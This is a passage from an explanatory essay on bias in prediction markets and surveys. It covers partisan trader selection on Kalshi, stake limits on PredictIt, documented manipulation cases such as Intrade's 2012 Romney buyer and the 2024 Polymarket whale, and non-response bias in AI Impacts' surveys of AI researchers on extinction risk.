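| 1 | 13% | 0.1% | 27% | 6.8 |
| 2–10 | 57% | 1.9% | 56% | 6.9 |
| 11–100 | 24% | 4.7% | 59% | 4.5 |
| Over 100 | 5% | 93% | 65% | −0.2 |

People who traded once put 73% of their money on Harris. Party loyalty doesn't seem to explain this, since both Republican and Democratic one-trade users favoured the Democratic side. Harris contracts cost around 40 cents for most of the month, and casual bettors may have liked the larger payout. One-trade users lost 56% of what they traded.

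The partisan gap disappears among people with more than 100 trades. But many of them may be market makers, who offer to buy and sell and hold both sides as inventory, so their positions are weak evidence of their opinions. Crane and Strumpf therefore separated out two-sided traders, those with at least 10% of their money on the side they held less of. Among people with over 100 trades, two-sided traders supplied four-fifths of the volume and showed no partisan gap, while one-sided traders still showed a gap of 4.8 points. Frequent trading alone evidently doesn't remove the gap.

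The 93% figure exaggerates these traders' weight in the price because it counts every purchase and sale, and active traders buy and sell the same contracts repeatedly. The model instead weights people by the money they commit. Purchases of the two main presidential contracts measure this more closely, though still imperfectly. People with 100 trades or fewer supplied $76.5 million of the $168.6 million spent on these contracts, or 45%.

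Even at a 45% share, casual traders' politics probably moved the price very little. The selection gap was only 4.5 points when each trader counts equally, and most traders are casual. Among people with ten trades or fewer, those living in areas 10 points more Republican put about 5 points more of their money on Republican outcomes. Multiplying the two gives a shift of roughly 2 points in casual traders' money and about 1 point in the total. Crane and Strumpf ran a similar check by reweighting each area to its population, which raised the Republican share of purchases from 58.5% to 60.2%. If geography distorted the price at all, it made Trump look slightly less likely to win.

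All of this comes from one month before one election. The heavy traders who backed Trump and won may have been skilled or lucky, and one result isn't enough to tell which. Zip codes are also an imprecise measure of traders' politics, since people who bet on elections may differ from their neighbours. In areas that voted more than 75% for one party, where zip codes are more reliable, the gap between residents of Republican and Democratic areas was 31 to 37 points among people with ten trades or fewer and −2.5 points among those with over 100. Poor measurement therefore probably didn't hide a large gap among heavy traders. Kalshi, which benefits from the conclusion, supplied the data, and repeating the analysis would require the same access.

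A more serious limit is that Kalshi's price may have originated in another market. It closely followed prices on Polymarket, on the Betfair betting exchange and at British bookmakers, and nobody has comparable records of who traded there. If Polymarket's traders had leaned towards Trump, a trader with no political views could have carried that lean to Kalshi by keeping the two prices in line. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that they cannot tell where the price originated. Their evidence shows that Kalshi's own traders did not distort the price, but not that the price was free of distortion.

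### What a stake limit does

In the model, well-informed traders correct the price by staking far more money than enthusiasts, and a limit on stakes prevents that. Using the earlier beliefs of 35% for enthusiasts and 20% for neutral professionals, if 900 enthusiasts stake $100 each and ten professionals stake $30,000 each, the enthusiasts have 23% of the money and the price is about 23.5%. A limit of $850 per person leaves the enthusiasts' stakes unchanged but cuts the professionals' total from $300,000 to $8,500. The enthusiasts then have 91% of the money, and the price rises to almost 34%.

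PredictIt, a small US exchange set up for research, had that limit on each contract. Crane and Strumpf examined 962 people who traded its 2016 contract on Trump against Hillary Clinton, and they knew the party registration of some of them. Registered Democrats placed 36% of their shares on Trump, and registered Republicans placed 58%. This comparison includes only 178 Democrats and 61 Republicans. The other traders, most of whom had no recorded party, placed 59% on Trump.

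This 22-point difference is several times as large as the gaps in the Kalshi table, as the model predicts for a capped market. But party registration measures a trader's politics much more precisely than a zip code does, so some of the contrast comes from the different measures. Kalshi's casual traders in strongly partisan areas differed by more than 22 points. The exchanges differ mainly in their heavy traders, whose money showed no such gap on Kalshi.

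On PredictIt, people who had donated to Clinton's campaign bought Trump contracts more heavily than otherwise similar traders. Crane and Strumpf interpret this as insurance, since a Clinton donor who held Trump contracts would at least be paid if Trump won. Insurance can distort a price too, because the buyer is willing to pay more than the contract is worth. That would raise the price of the feared outcome, so a market full of worried people might overstate a danger even if none of them believed the number.

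A stake limit such as PredictIt's makes a distortion easier to sustain, but does not show that one exists. In the final month of the 2024 campaign, PredictIt gave Trump an average chance of 53%, while uncapped markets gave him 57% to 60%. Trump's victory makes the capped price look worse, but it is only one result, which limits all the 2024 comparisons. PredictIt's Brier scores were only slightly worse than Kalshi's in the four state contests they shared: 0.193 against 0.182 for the presidential vote in Georgia and Wisconsin, and 0.119 against 0.117 for the Senate races in Arizona and Ohio.

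### Longer records and contrary findings

Zitzewitz's *Are Prediction Markets Politically Biased?* (2026) covers far more elections, with returns from 1880 to 2025. According to Crane and Strumpf, he found no evidence that markets overpriced candidates of the left or the right, or that they mispriced candidates of particular demographic groups in recent elections.

This is better evidence against a permanent lean than against a lean in any one election, because the errors would cancel in the average if traders favoured the left in some years and the right in others. Small leans are also hard to detect. If a party were overpriced by 3 points in close races, it would take about 1,100 independent races for buyers' average loss to exceed two standard errors, and races held on the same night are not independent.

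The oldest evidence comes from New York, where people bet openly on presidential elections from the 1880s to the 1940s. Crane and Strumpf traced 80 bettors whom newspapers named in 1900. All were men, and 44% were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6% of men in the city. The betting favorite still won 14 of the 15 elections from 1884 to 1940, although Free Systems' *Inside the Markets Aggregating Political Reality* reports that these markets became less accurate after polling arrived. This record is weak evidence about whether a 60% price should have been 55%.

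*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 contracts in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On PredictIt, the exchange that caps stakes, 93% of markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. This is the opposite of the order we would expect if large stakes improved prices.

The exchanges listed different contracts, though, and an exchange that lists many close races will predict a smaller share of its contracts correctly. The same-day Brier scores for the four shared contests avoid that problem, and PredictIt had no advantage on them. The percentages are therefore weak evidence that a stake limit helps.

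Clinton and Huang also found that prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges, which is harder to dismiss. The opportunities to profit were greatest in the last two weeks, when money was pouring in. Crane and Strumpf also report that Polymarket's Trump price averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's. Someone could have bought Yes on Kalshi for about 57 cents and No on Polymarket for about 40.5, paying 97.6 cents for a guaranteed dollar before fees. At least one of the prices was wrong, and traders had not closed the gap. One likely reason is that Polymarket was officially closed to Americans, so few people could trade on both exchanges. The gap is an odds multiplier of only 1.1, but it shows that an easy profit does not always attract enough traders to remove an error.

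Correcting a distorted price also seems to depend on a fairly small group of traders. Chloe Feng's *Minority Report* (summarised in Capital Spectator's *Research Review*, 2026) examined 338 Polymarket markets on whether a company would beat analysts' earnings forecasts. Feng concludes that a small minority of contrarian traders drives the accuracy of these prices. Company earnings are a favourable case, because professionals already study them and the answer comes soon. An obscure question may not attract such traders.

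### Where traders fail to correct the price

Prices can lean towards one side when few traders have better information, as they did in Manifold markets on people's own goals. These markets leaned towards Yes by 4.4 points on average, 3.5 points more than markets on outside events. The difference was still 2.2 points when Chen and colleagues compared markets at the same price.

The excess in prices on personal goals appeared within the first day of trading, even where the person who set the goal never traded. During that day, traders pushed prices on outside events down towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but barely moved prices on personal goals. The person who set the goal did not cause the error by opening the market at an optimistic price, because opening prices on personal goals were if anything too low relative to other markets.

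The person had most of the useful information. Their orders accounted for 38% of the eventual price movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events, and much of that 38% came late. Traders who had dealt with the person before were no better than strangers at picking the winning side.

The selection-gap formula would miss this kind of error because it measures how traders differ from a wider group, and here almost any group of outsiders might have made the same mistake. Volume was also low, with a median of 383 units of play money from outside traders compared with 1,542 in the main comparison group. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Manifold in which randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks, especially in markets with few traders.

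Trading with real money doesn't always remove a bias either. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that traders bet too heavily on Yes in markets that mostly end in No. Market makers take the other side, and they can keep profiting from the bias only if Yes remains somewhat overpriced. This qualifies the reassurance that Crane and Strumpf take from two-sided traders, who have good reason to limit a popular error but may also profit from whatever remains of it.

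Bookmakers have even more freedom to leave a price biased, because they set the odds themselves. Levitt (2004), in *Why Are Gambling Markets Organised So Differently from Financial Markets?*, found that bookmakers knowingly accept lopsided betting on American football, contrary to the common belief that they adjust their prices until equal money comes in on both sides. Bettors preferred favourites, so bookmakers made favourites slightly too expensive and earned more than they would have from a balanced book. The overpricing had to stay small, because skilled bettors would otherwise have bet on the underdogs.

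In *Sentiment in the Betting Market on Spanish Football*, Forrest and Simmons (2008) found that bookmakers offered better odds on the more popular team, plausibly because they were competing for the business of its fans. Better odds imply a lower probability, so these odds understated the popular team's chance. Marking down a team's chance because it had many supporters would have increased the error.

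Both results can be right, because a bookmaker has reason to charge more to fans who will bet at any price and to offer better odds to fans who shop around. A reader therefore can't tell which way a bookmaker's odds are off just from knowing which side the public likes. On an exchange, where traders set the price, extra demand for one side should only push that side's price up.

### Examining a particular price

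A simple formula shows how one-sided the money would have to be to produce a given price. If enthusiasts put the probability at e, everyone else puts it at the best estimate q, and the price is P, the enthusiasts' share of the money must be (P − q)/(e − q). Polymarket's price for Flávio Bolsonaro was 80.2% on the day before Brazil's runoff. If the evidence supported 55% and his enthusiasts put his chance at 90% on average, they needed 72% of the money. If they put it at only 75%, no amount of their money could have produced the price. The result depends heavily on e, which is usually a guess, but an impossible or implausible share is a good reason to look for another explanation.

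The next step is to find out who holds each side. This is partly possible on Polymarket, where researchers can follow individual accounts through the public record of trades, but on Kalshi it requires data from the exchange. Demographics are a poor substitute. Among people on Kalshi with ten trades or fewer, for example, men put a smaller share of their money on Republican outcomes than women did. It matters more whether people with a known leaning bet in line with it, and how much money they have committed. Someone with one very large position may have other motives, including a wish to move the price.

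A recognisable group of enthusiasts may not be the source of a pricing error. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked Polymarket accounts by how strongly they had favoured longshots in the past. The top tenth made 26.6% of the following month's purchases below 10 cents. Their returns were about as poor as everyone else's, which counts against blaming longshot prices on these habitual buyers.

Stake limits are easy to look up. If a Yes contract on PredictIt costs 32 cents and a trader's best estimate is 20%, the trader could spend $850 on 1,250 No contracts and expect to gain $150 before fees, which hardly justifies a week's research. In 2008, 19 economists who supported prediction markets proposed a limit of around $2,000 a year per person (Morrow 2026, *Economists have long pushed for prediction markets*). Such a limit would protect gamblers from large losses, but it would also make traders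 less able to correct prices.

A market without limits may still be too small to attract anyone. Depth, the amount of money it takes to move the price by a cent or two, is more informative than the exchange's total volume. Kalshi's 24 contracts on individual House districts drew $236,000 in total in 2024, or just under $10,000 each. Over six days their average Brier score was 0.241, worse than the 0.192 of FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model. Crane and Strumpf calculate that someone who traded on the model's forecasts would have made 58 cents per dollar before fees. That profit suggests that nobody had made much effort to correct the prices, though two dozen races on one night are too few to prove that low volume was the cause.

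Small primaries may have a similar problem. HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) reports that the Campaign for Accountability, an advocacy group, analyzed 645 primaries. In races that the group classed as competitive, underdogs won about 30% more often than Kalshi's prices implied, so an underdog priced at 20% would have won about 26% of the time. But if the group classed races as competitive because the final votes were close, underdogs in those races would have won more often than their prices implied even if the prices were accurate.

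Where account-level data exist, it is useful to calculate the share of volume from two-sided traders. In the Kalshi data, that share rose from 17% among people with 2 to 10 trades to 92% among those with more than 5,000. A low share in another market would mean that most of the money is backing an opinion, so the balance of opinions would strongly affect the price. A high share doesn't rule out distortion by one-sided traders, because the two-sided traders may be copying prices from another exchange. In that case, the traders on that exchange would need to be examined.

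The last step is to calculate what a trader would have earned by correcting the price. This is the return on buying No, (P − q)/(1 − P), minus fees and the cost of tying up the money. If the error is small and the contract has years to run, the return after these costs may be close to zero, and one-sided traders can then keep the price wrong for a long time.

The Brazilian price was at the other extreme. If Lula's chance was really 45%, his contracts cost 20 cents and were worth 45 cents, an expected gain of 125% in about a day. Brazil's ban kept many local traders away, but professionals elsewhere could have bought the contracts, and Kalshi's price for Bolsonaro was within 3 points of Polymarket's. Either those professionals had too little money or confidence to outweigh Bolsonaro's supporters, or they too believed he would probably win.

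## Checking whether someone is paying to move the price

A trader who overrates a candidate pushes the price up but expects to profit from the bet, so they try to buy cheaply and stop once the price reaches their own estimate. A manipulator also pushes the price up, but expects to lose money on the bet and accepts the loss because they benefit from a higher published price. They therefore have no reason to try to buy cheaply.

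### When manipulation pays

Manipulation pays if the publicity is worth more than the expected trading loss for as long as the manipulator holds the price away from the best estimate. The log-utility model, in which traders stake more the further the price is from their belief, gives a rough figure for the loss. Suppose the other traders have total wealth W and their mean belief equals the best estimate, q. At a higher price P they want to bet against the event with W(P − q)/(P(1 − P)) contracts, and the manipulator has to take the other side of all of them. Each contract loses P − q on average, so the expected loss is

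W(P − q)² / (P(1 − P))

If the other traders have $1 million, raising the price from 40 to 50 cents requires buying 400,000 contracts for $200,000, at an expected loss of $40,000. Raising it to 45 cents has an expected loss of only about $10,000, because the loss grows roughly with the square of the price change. If the other traders have only $10,000 in total, the expected loss on the ten-cent increase is $400.

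The manipulator's loss can grow over time, since outsiders may notice the chance to profit and bring new money that the manipulator also has to bet against. The loss shrinks if other traders treat the price as evidence. If they move their beliefs halfway towards the price, they bet half as much against the manipulator, and the manipulator's expected loss also halves.

The value of the publicity is harder to estimate. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, suggest that a partisan might pay for a better price to keep donations coming, sustain volunteers' morale or raise turnout. Occasionally a trader can make money directly from moving the price. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* describes a side market that settled according to Polymarket's main election price on 6 September 2024. Users accused wealthy traders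 of pushing the main price to win a $4 million pot. If so, the traders needed to hold the price only until the side market settled.

### Why a manipulator might improve the price

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulators can make prices more accurate. They start from a standard model by Albert Kyle, in which some traders have information about the contract's value and others trade for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the total of their orders and uses it to set the price. Informed traders make a profit because the unrelated orders hide theirs.

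Hanson and Oprea model a manipulator who wants the price close to some target, which the other traders don't know. If traders expect the manipulator to push the price up by 5 points on average, they allow for those 5 points, so the average push has no effect. The unpredictable part adds noise, which increases the profit for anyone who knows the true value, so more people find it worthwhile to do research.

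Hanson went further in a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, predicting that a real-money market would become more accurate as more wealthy interests were known to want to manipulate it. His prediction depends on three premises.

Someone must have enough capital to bet against the manipulator. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004) presents an early version of the model, which assumes risk-neutral traders, who don't mind how much they stake. Real traders run out of money or become unwilling to risk more. Traders must also suspect manipulation, because otherwise they will mistake the manipulator's orders for information. And they must expect to be paid, so the argument is weak for a contract that settles in ten years and fails for one on human extinction.

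Laboratory results depend on how much money the manipulators have, because other traders need enough money of their own to correct the price. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave some traders an incentive to raise the price. Those traders made higher offers, but the others adjusted the prices at which they would trade, and accuracy did not suffer. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who had to forecast an asset's value from market prices alone. Some traders tried to mislead these observers, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded traders whose only goal was manipulation could make the price uninformative and mislead the people relying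 on it.

### Attacks that faded within hours

*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) provides the best-known evidence that markets resist manipulation. On 15 October 2004, a single trader on the exchange TradeSports drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. Within five minutes of the attack's start, the cumulative price change was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The price took about 45 minutes to recover from a 13-point drop a month earlier.

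The October trader invested about $20,000 and would have lost a little over 10% of it by buying the contracts back immediately. The Wall Street Journal covered the episode, and a full-page advertisement there cost about $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf therefore think the attack may have succeeded as publicity even though the price recovered. But this comparison overstates the value of the coverage to the trader, since much of it was about a suspicious trade.

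Rhode and Strumpf also studied the old New York election betting markets, where newspapers often accused party operatives of staging fake bets. Prices returned to near their earlier level within days of an alleged attack. But historians cannot observe what the price would have been without the attack, and news may have moved the price at the same time.

Rhode and Strumpf placed random bets in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, during the 2000 presidential race. Their bets made up about 2% of total volume. Iowa ran two linked markets on the race, so when they bet in only one, they could use the other to see how prices moved without their bets. Prices typically returned to their earlier level within a few hours. They made only 15 bets, too few to rule out a small lasting effect.

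### The Romney buyer on Intrade

Rothschild and Sethi found a much longer-lasting distortion in Intrade's records of the 2012 presidential election, which cover almost 300,000 transactions by 6,300 accounts. One account, which they call Trader B, bet only on Mitt Romney or against Barack Obama. It supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney and lost almost $6.9 million.

On the afternoon of election day, Intrade had standing bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 cents per dollar of payout, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71 cents. Anyone who wanted to push Obama's price above that level first had to buy all the contracts on offer. Obama's price moved with the news on Betfair but barely moved for hours on Intrade. Trader B spent over $375,000 in 90 minutes to keep these orders in place. The trader stopped at about 9pm, just as polls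 closed in Colorado, the last swing state to finish voting, and Obama's price on Intrade quickly jumped to Betfair's level.

Rothschild and Sethi consider manipulation likely but cannot prove it. A sincere Romney supporter could have bought the same bet more cheaply on Betfair, although Americans would have found that difficult. Someone might also have bought Romney contracts to insure investments that would lose value if he won. But share prices rose slightly as Obama's victory became clear, so the bet would have been poor insurance for a broad portfolio.

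The $6.9 million loss overstates the cost of the scheme, because it depends on the election result as well as the price Trader B paid. In the last months of the race, Obama's price was usually 5 to 10 points higher on Betfair than on Intrade. If Betfair was right and Trader B paid 30 cents for every Romney contract, the expected loss was between $1.1 million and $2.3 million. By comparison, candidates and their supporters spent over $2.6 billion on the 2012 presidential race. At a Romney price of 30 cents, a gap of 5 to 10 points multiplies his odds by 1.3 to 1.7.

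The case is a good test of Hanson and Oprea's premises. Traders suspected manipulation, since people were posting screenshots of the strange orders online that afternoon, and the contract would pay out within hours. But the premise that traders have enough capital did not hold. Clearing the offers on Obama would have taken more than $100,000, and traders could not transfer money to Intrade at short notice. There were also few traders willing to bet on either candidate, as 87% of accounts never switched sides.

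### Small pushes that lasted for weeks

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran the largest field experiment, on the play-money site Manifold. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought Yes until the price rose by 5 points, in another they bought No until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. Each bet cost at most about $2, at the rate at which users could convert Manifold's currency into charitable donations.

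| Time after the bet | Gap between the Yes and No groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect of Rasooly and Rozzi's bets on market prices remained after two months. The markets had an average of 27 traders each when they bet, and the effect lasted longer in less active ones. After a week, it had shrunk by 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17% in the rest. It had shrunk by about half in markets where someone had traded in the day before the bet. It had also shrunk by about half where Metaculus had the same question, compared with 23% elsewhere, perhaps because traders there had another forecast to consult. The Metaculus difference is only weakly significant, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

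Play money doesn't seem to explain the result. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They pushed prices by 4 points, which cost $15.72 on average. The gap shrank, possibly faster than before, but prices in the Yes group were still higher on each of the six days with complete data.

The contrast with TradeSports may be partly due to the size of the push. A 44-point fall with no news is an obvious mistake that any trader can profit from correcting, but a 5-point move could easily reflect something another trader knows. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders reverse less of a push when they learn more from the price. Small distortions are cheaper to create and may also be harder to remove.

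It is less clear how far this applies to the largest markets. They have more traders, but reversing a manipulator's effect on the price there requires risking far more money. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with one very rich, biased trader, or "whale". The whale moved the price in proportion to its share of the money, and the effect lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to revise their beliefs.

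The simulated whale was mistaken but trying to make a profit. A manipulator willing to lose money might persist for longer. The other simulated traders also kept receiving signals centred on the truth, which makes eventual correction likely. The simulation is better evidence about what slows a correction than about how long a real one would take.

Smart and colleagues suggest limiting how much each trader can stake, which would have prevented Trader B from running the campaign from a single account. Because such limits also restrict traders who would correct the price, they help most when the manipulator is much richer than everyone else.

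### The French trader on Polymarket

In October 2024, one buyer used four Polymarket accounts to spend more than $45 million on contracts that paid out if Donald Trump won. Polymarket's prices implied a higher chance of a Trump win than poll-based forecasts did, and many people suspected the buyer was trying to make him look like the winner. Rajiv Sethi, who had studied Trader B, told the Wall Street Journal that manipulation was the likely explanation.

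The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets* (2024) reported the exchange's denial, which was weak evidence because Polymarket had an interest in being believed. The buyer was a French trader known as Théo, who said his only aim was to make money (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *The French 'whale' who made massive pro-Trump bets*). Crane and Strumpf recount that Sethi withdrew his suggestion two weeks after making it, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

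Théo's trading is better evidence of his motives than his own account. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in *How the Trump Whale made money betting on prediction markets* (2024), reported that he split his purchases into small orders across several accounts to keep the price from rising. Someone paying for a higher price would have had no reason to hide purchases meant to raise it. He also had a reason to disagree with the polls, since he believed that Trump supporters were less likely to talk to pollsters. Observers had wrongly inferred from the size of his bet that he was trying to raise the price.

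Théo made about $85 million betting on Trump, but a sincere trader with that much money can still distort a price if his belief is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* argues that Trump contracts were about 10 cents too expensive, even though Trump won.

### News partnerships

When a prediction market supplies its prices to a news outlet, moving those prices becomes more valuable but not necessarily more expensive. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) discusses Kalshi's agreements to supply live prices to CNN and CNBC. It repeats a scenario from the political scientist Andy Hall, in which J.D. Vance's price surges during the 2028 campaign and CNN covers the rise at length. Reports then appear that foreign-backed traders paid for the rise, and nobody can quickly tell whether they did.

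Someone seeking this kind of coverage may gain more from a brief jump in the price than from a high price. Rothschild and Sethi cite an experiment with over 23,000 Dutch participants, in which presenting a party's polling figures as a recent gain increased support for it, while its level of support in the polls had no significant effect. It is unclear whether market prices influence voters in the same way. Hall himself doubts that manipulation would sway enough people to decide an election.

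Moving the price can take very little money in minor races. In August 2026, Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's congressional elections and found that 87% had less than $10,000 in volume. In 69% of those with current orders to examine, $100 was enough to move the price by at least 5 cents. Volume usually grows as an election approaches, and another $100 may move the price back. But a broadcaster that shows the latest price from such a market could be showing the effect of one person's $100 trade. It could make the number it shows more expensive to manipulate by ignoring thin markets, as Hall recommends, or by averaging the price over several hours.

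### Signs of a paid price movement

Concentrated buying is easy to notice, but it occurred in both the 2012 and 2024 cases. How the two traders bought is much more informative.

| Sign | Romney buyer, 2012 | Trump buyer, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | About a quarter of all money on Romney | More than $45 million through four accounts |
| Sensitivity to price | Large visible orders that held the price in place | Small orders meant to keep the price low |
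| Gap between exchanges | Usually 5 to 10 points from Betfair | 2.4 points from Kalshi on average |

Some impatience is normal, since a trader with fresh news may buy quickly at any reasonable price. Leaving large orders open for hours while news arrives is much stranger, because better-informed traders can trade against them whenever the price is wrong.

A price reversal after the buying stops is also evidence of manipulation, especially if the price returns to the level on another exchange, as it did on Intrade. But reversals are common without manipulation. Clinton and Huang found them often in the 2024 presidential markets, where traders may have overreacted to news. They also found that the prices of Trump and Harris contracts did not add up to $1 on 62 of the 65 days before the election. Because this mismatch appears on 95% of days anyway, seeing it can raise the odds of manipulation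 by a factor of at most 1.05.

A large price gap between exchanges that always favours the same side is more suspicious. Its absence doesn't rule out manipulation, though, since a distorted price can spread from one exchange to another.

The expected-loss formula provides a final check. Suppose the evidence before Brazil's runoff supported a 55% chance that Flávio Bolsonaro would win, but a manipulator held the price of his contract at 80 cents. Under the log-utility model, the manipulator would have had to stake 1.25 times the combined wealth of everyone else in the market, with an expected loss equal to 39% of that wealth. Even if the other traders had moved their beliefs halfway towards the price, the stake would have been more than 60% of their wealth. A buyer that large should be visible in Polymarket's public trading record. If none appears, manipulation could explain only a small part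 of the gap between 55% and 80 cents.

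## Checking who answered a survey or joined a forecasting panel

A survey has no traders to correct for an unrepresentative group of respondents. If the people who reply are more worried about AI than the people who don't, the median estimate of AI risk will be too high.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, a survey of people attending a public event at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" fell in the 40–60% range. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to almost the same question in 2023. If we take the audience's median as 50%, its odds were 19 times as high as the researchers'. People who choose to attend an event on this subject are probably more worried than most, but part of the gap has other causes, since the audience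 chose from ranges and answered after more than two more years of AI progress.

### How reply rates change the result

A group's beliefs count in a survey in proportion to how many of its members reply, just as they count in a market in proportion to the group's money. Suppose a third of the researchers on an invitation list put the risk of disaster at 10% or more, and they are twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Half of the respondents will then hold that view, because doubling the relative reply rate doubles the odds from 1:2 to 1:1.

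In general, the odds that a respondent is worried equal the odds for the whole list multiplied by the worried group's reply rate divided by the other group's. This odds multiplier applies to the share of worried people, not to the median probability.

The median can move by much more or not at all. Suppose two-thirds of the list would answer 2% and one-third would answer 20%. The median stays at 2% if the worried third are less than twice as likely as the others to reply, and jumps to 20% if they are more than twice as likely.

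### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 round. The team collected the names of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and found 18,459 working email addresses. After a small pilot, they offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation, and 2,778 people (15%) replied.

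AI Impacts ran the current round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 researchers and heard from 2,052, about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

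The median had doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their minds. Across the three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If 49% had, the median would have been below 10%.

A change in who replied could also have raised the median, since AI Impacts draws up a new list of researchers each time. In 2023, at least 41% of respondents gave 10% or more, whichever version of the question they saw. Raising that share to 51% would put the median at 10% or more, and it multiplies the odds by about 1.5. If worried researchers' reply rate had risen by half relative to everyone else's, that alone could account for the change. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the overall reply rate fell by a third.

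The invitation list itself probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less in the six venues. This gap would remain even if everyone invited replied.

### What the non-respondents could change

Suppose a fraction r of the invited researchers reply, and a fraction s of them give at least a 10% chance of disaster. If a fraction u of the non-respondents would have done the same, the share among everyone invited is

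rs + (1 − r)u

Nobody knows u, but it must lie between 0 and 1, which bounds the result. For 2023, the table uses 38%, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. For 2024, it uses 51%, which comes from the extinction questions. Because the questions differ, the columns do not measure change over time.

| Assumption about non-respondents | 2023: 15% replied, 38% gave at least 10% | 2024: 10% replied, 51% gave at least 10% |
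|---|---|---|
| None would give 10% or more | 6% | 5% |
| Half as likely as respondents to do so | 22% | 28% |
| As likely as respondents | 38% | 51% |
| All would give 10% or more | 91% | 95% |

The outer bounds are almost useless as estimates, because the true value would equal either one only if all the non-respondents agreed on a question that divides the respondents. But they are the only limits that follow from the replies alone. Any narrower range depends on an assumption about who did not reply.

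If non-respondents to the 2024 survey were half as likely as respondents to give 10% or more, researchers who would give that answer must have been about 2.7 times as likely to reply as the rest. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried a ratio of 3 in a forum discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, which cut a share of 40% to about 20%. The same ratio would cut the 51% in the 2024 survey to 26%.

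A ratio of 3 seems high compared with measured differences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, women replied at about 66% of the overall rate in 2023, which makes men about 1.6 times as likely as women to reply. If worry affected replying as much as sex did, the 51% would fall to about 40%. Worry could easily matter more than sex in a survey that openly advertised AI risk, but it should matter less when people don't know the survey's subject.

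A higher reply rate would narrow the bounds without any such argument. Another participant in the forum discussion proposed inviting a random 4,000 researchers and paying them more, for example $100 each. If half of them replied and 51% of those gave at least 10%, the share among everyone invited would lie between about 26% and 76%. That range is still wide, but it is much narrower than 5% to 95%, with about the same number of respondents.

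### Looking for signs of non-response bias

An invitation that hides the subject prevents some of the bias. The 2023 email described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Recipients could view three pages of questions before they had to answer any, and only the third mentioned human extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts reasons that if many researchers had avoided the survey because they disliked questions about extinction, more respondents would have quit when they reached those questions.

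The argument is good for 2023 but somewhat weaker for 2024, because the invitation linked to earlier surveys and the 2023 results had since made headlines. AI Impacts gave people who declined in 2024 a link to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that motive was.

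Another check compares early and late respondents, assuming that people who reply only after several reminders resemble people who never reply. In 2022, reminders raised the reply rate from 8–9% to about 17%, so the two groups would have been similar in size. Suppose 45% of the early group and 35% of the late group gave a probability of at least 10%. Using the late group's answers for everyone who never replied would lower the overall share from 40% to about 36%. However, late respondents may just have been busy, in which case they may not resemble people who never reply.

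Randomly assigning payments would provide a better comparison. In the 2023 pilot, AI Impacts offered $50 to one random group and nothing to another, and the group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate. If larger payments bring in more researchers and the median doesn't change, the added researchers probably hold similar views to those who would have replied anyway. AI Impacts suggests repeating the experiment with much larger payments.

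Researchers can also look up traits of the people who did not reply. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 paper by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups replied at similar rates. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher median risks, so their lower response rate made the published number too low, if anything.

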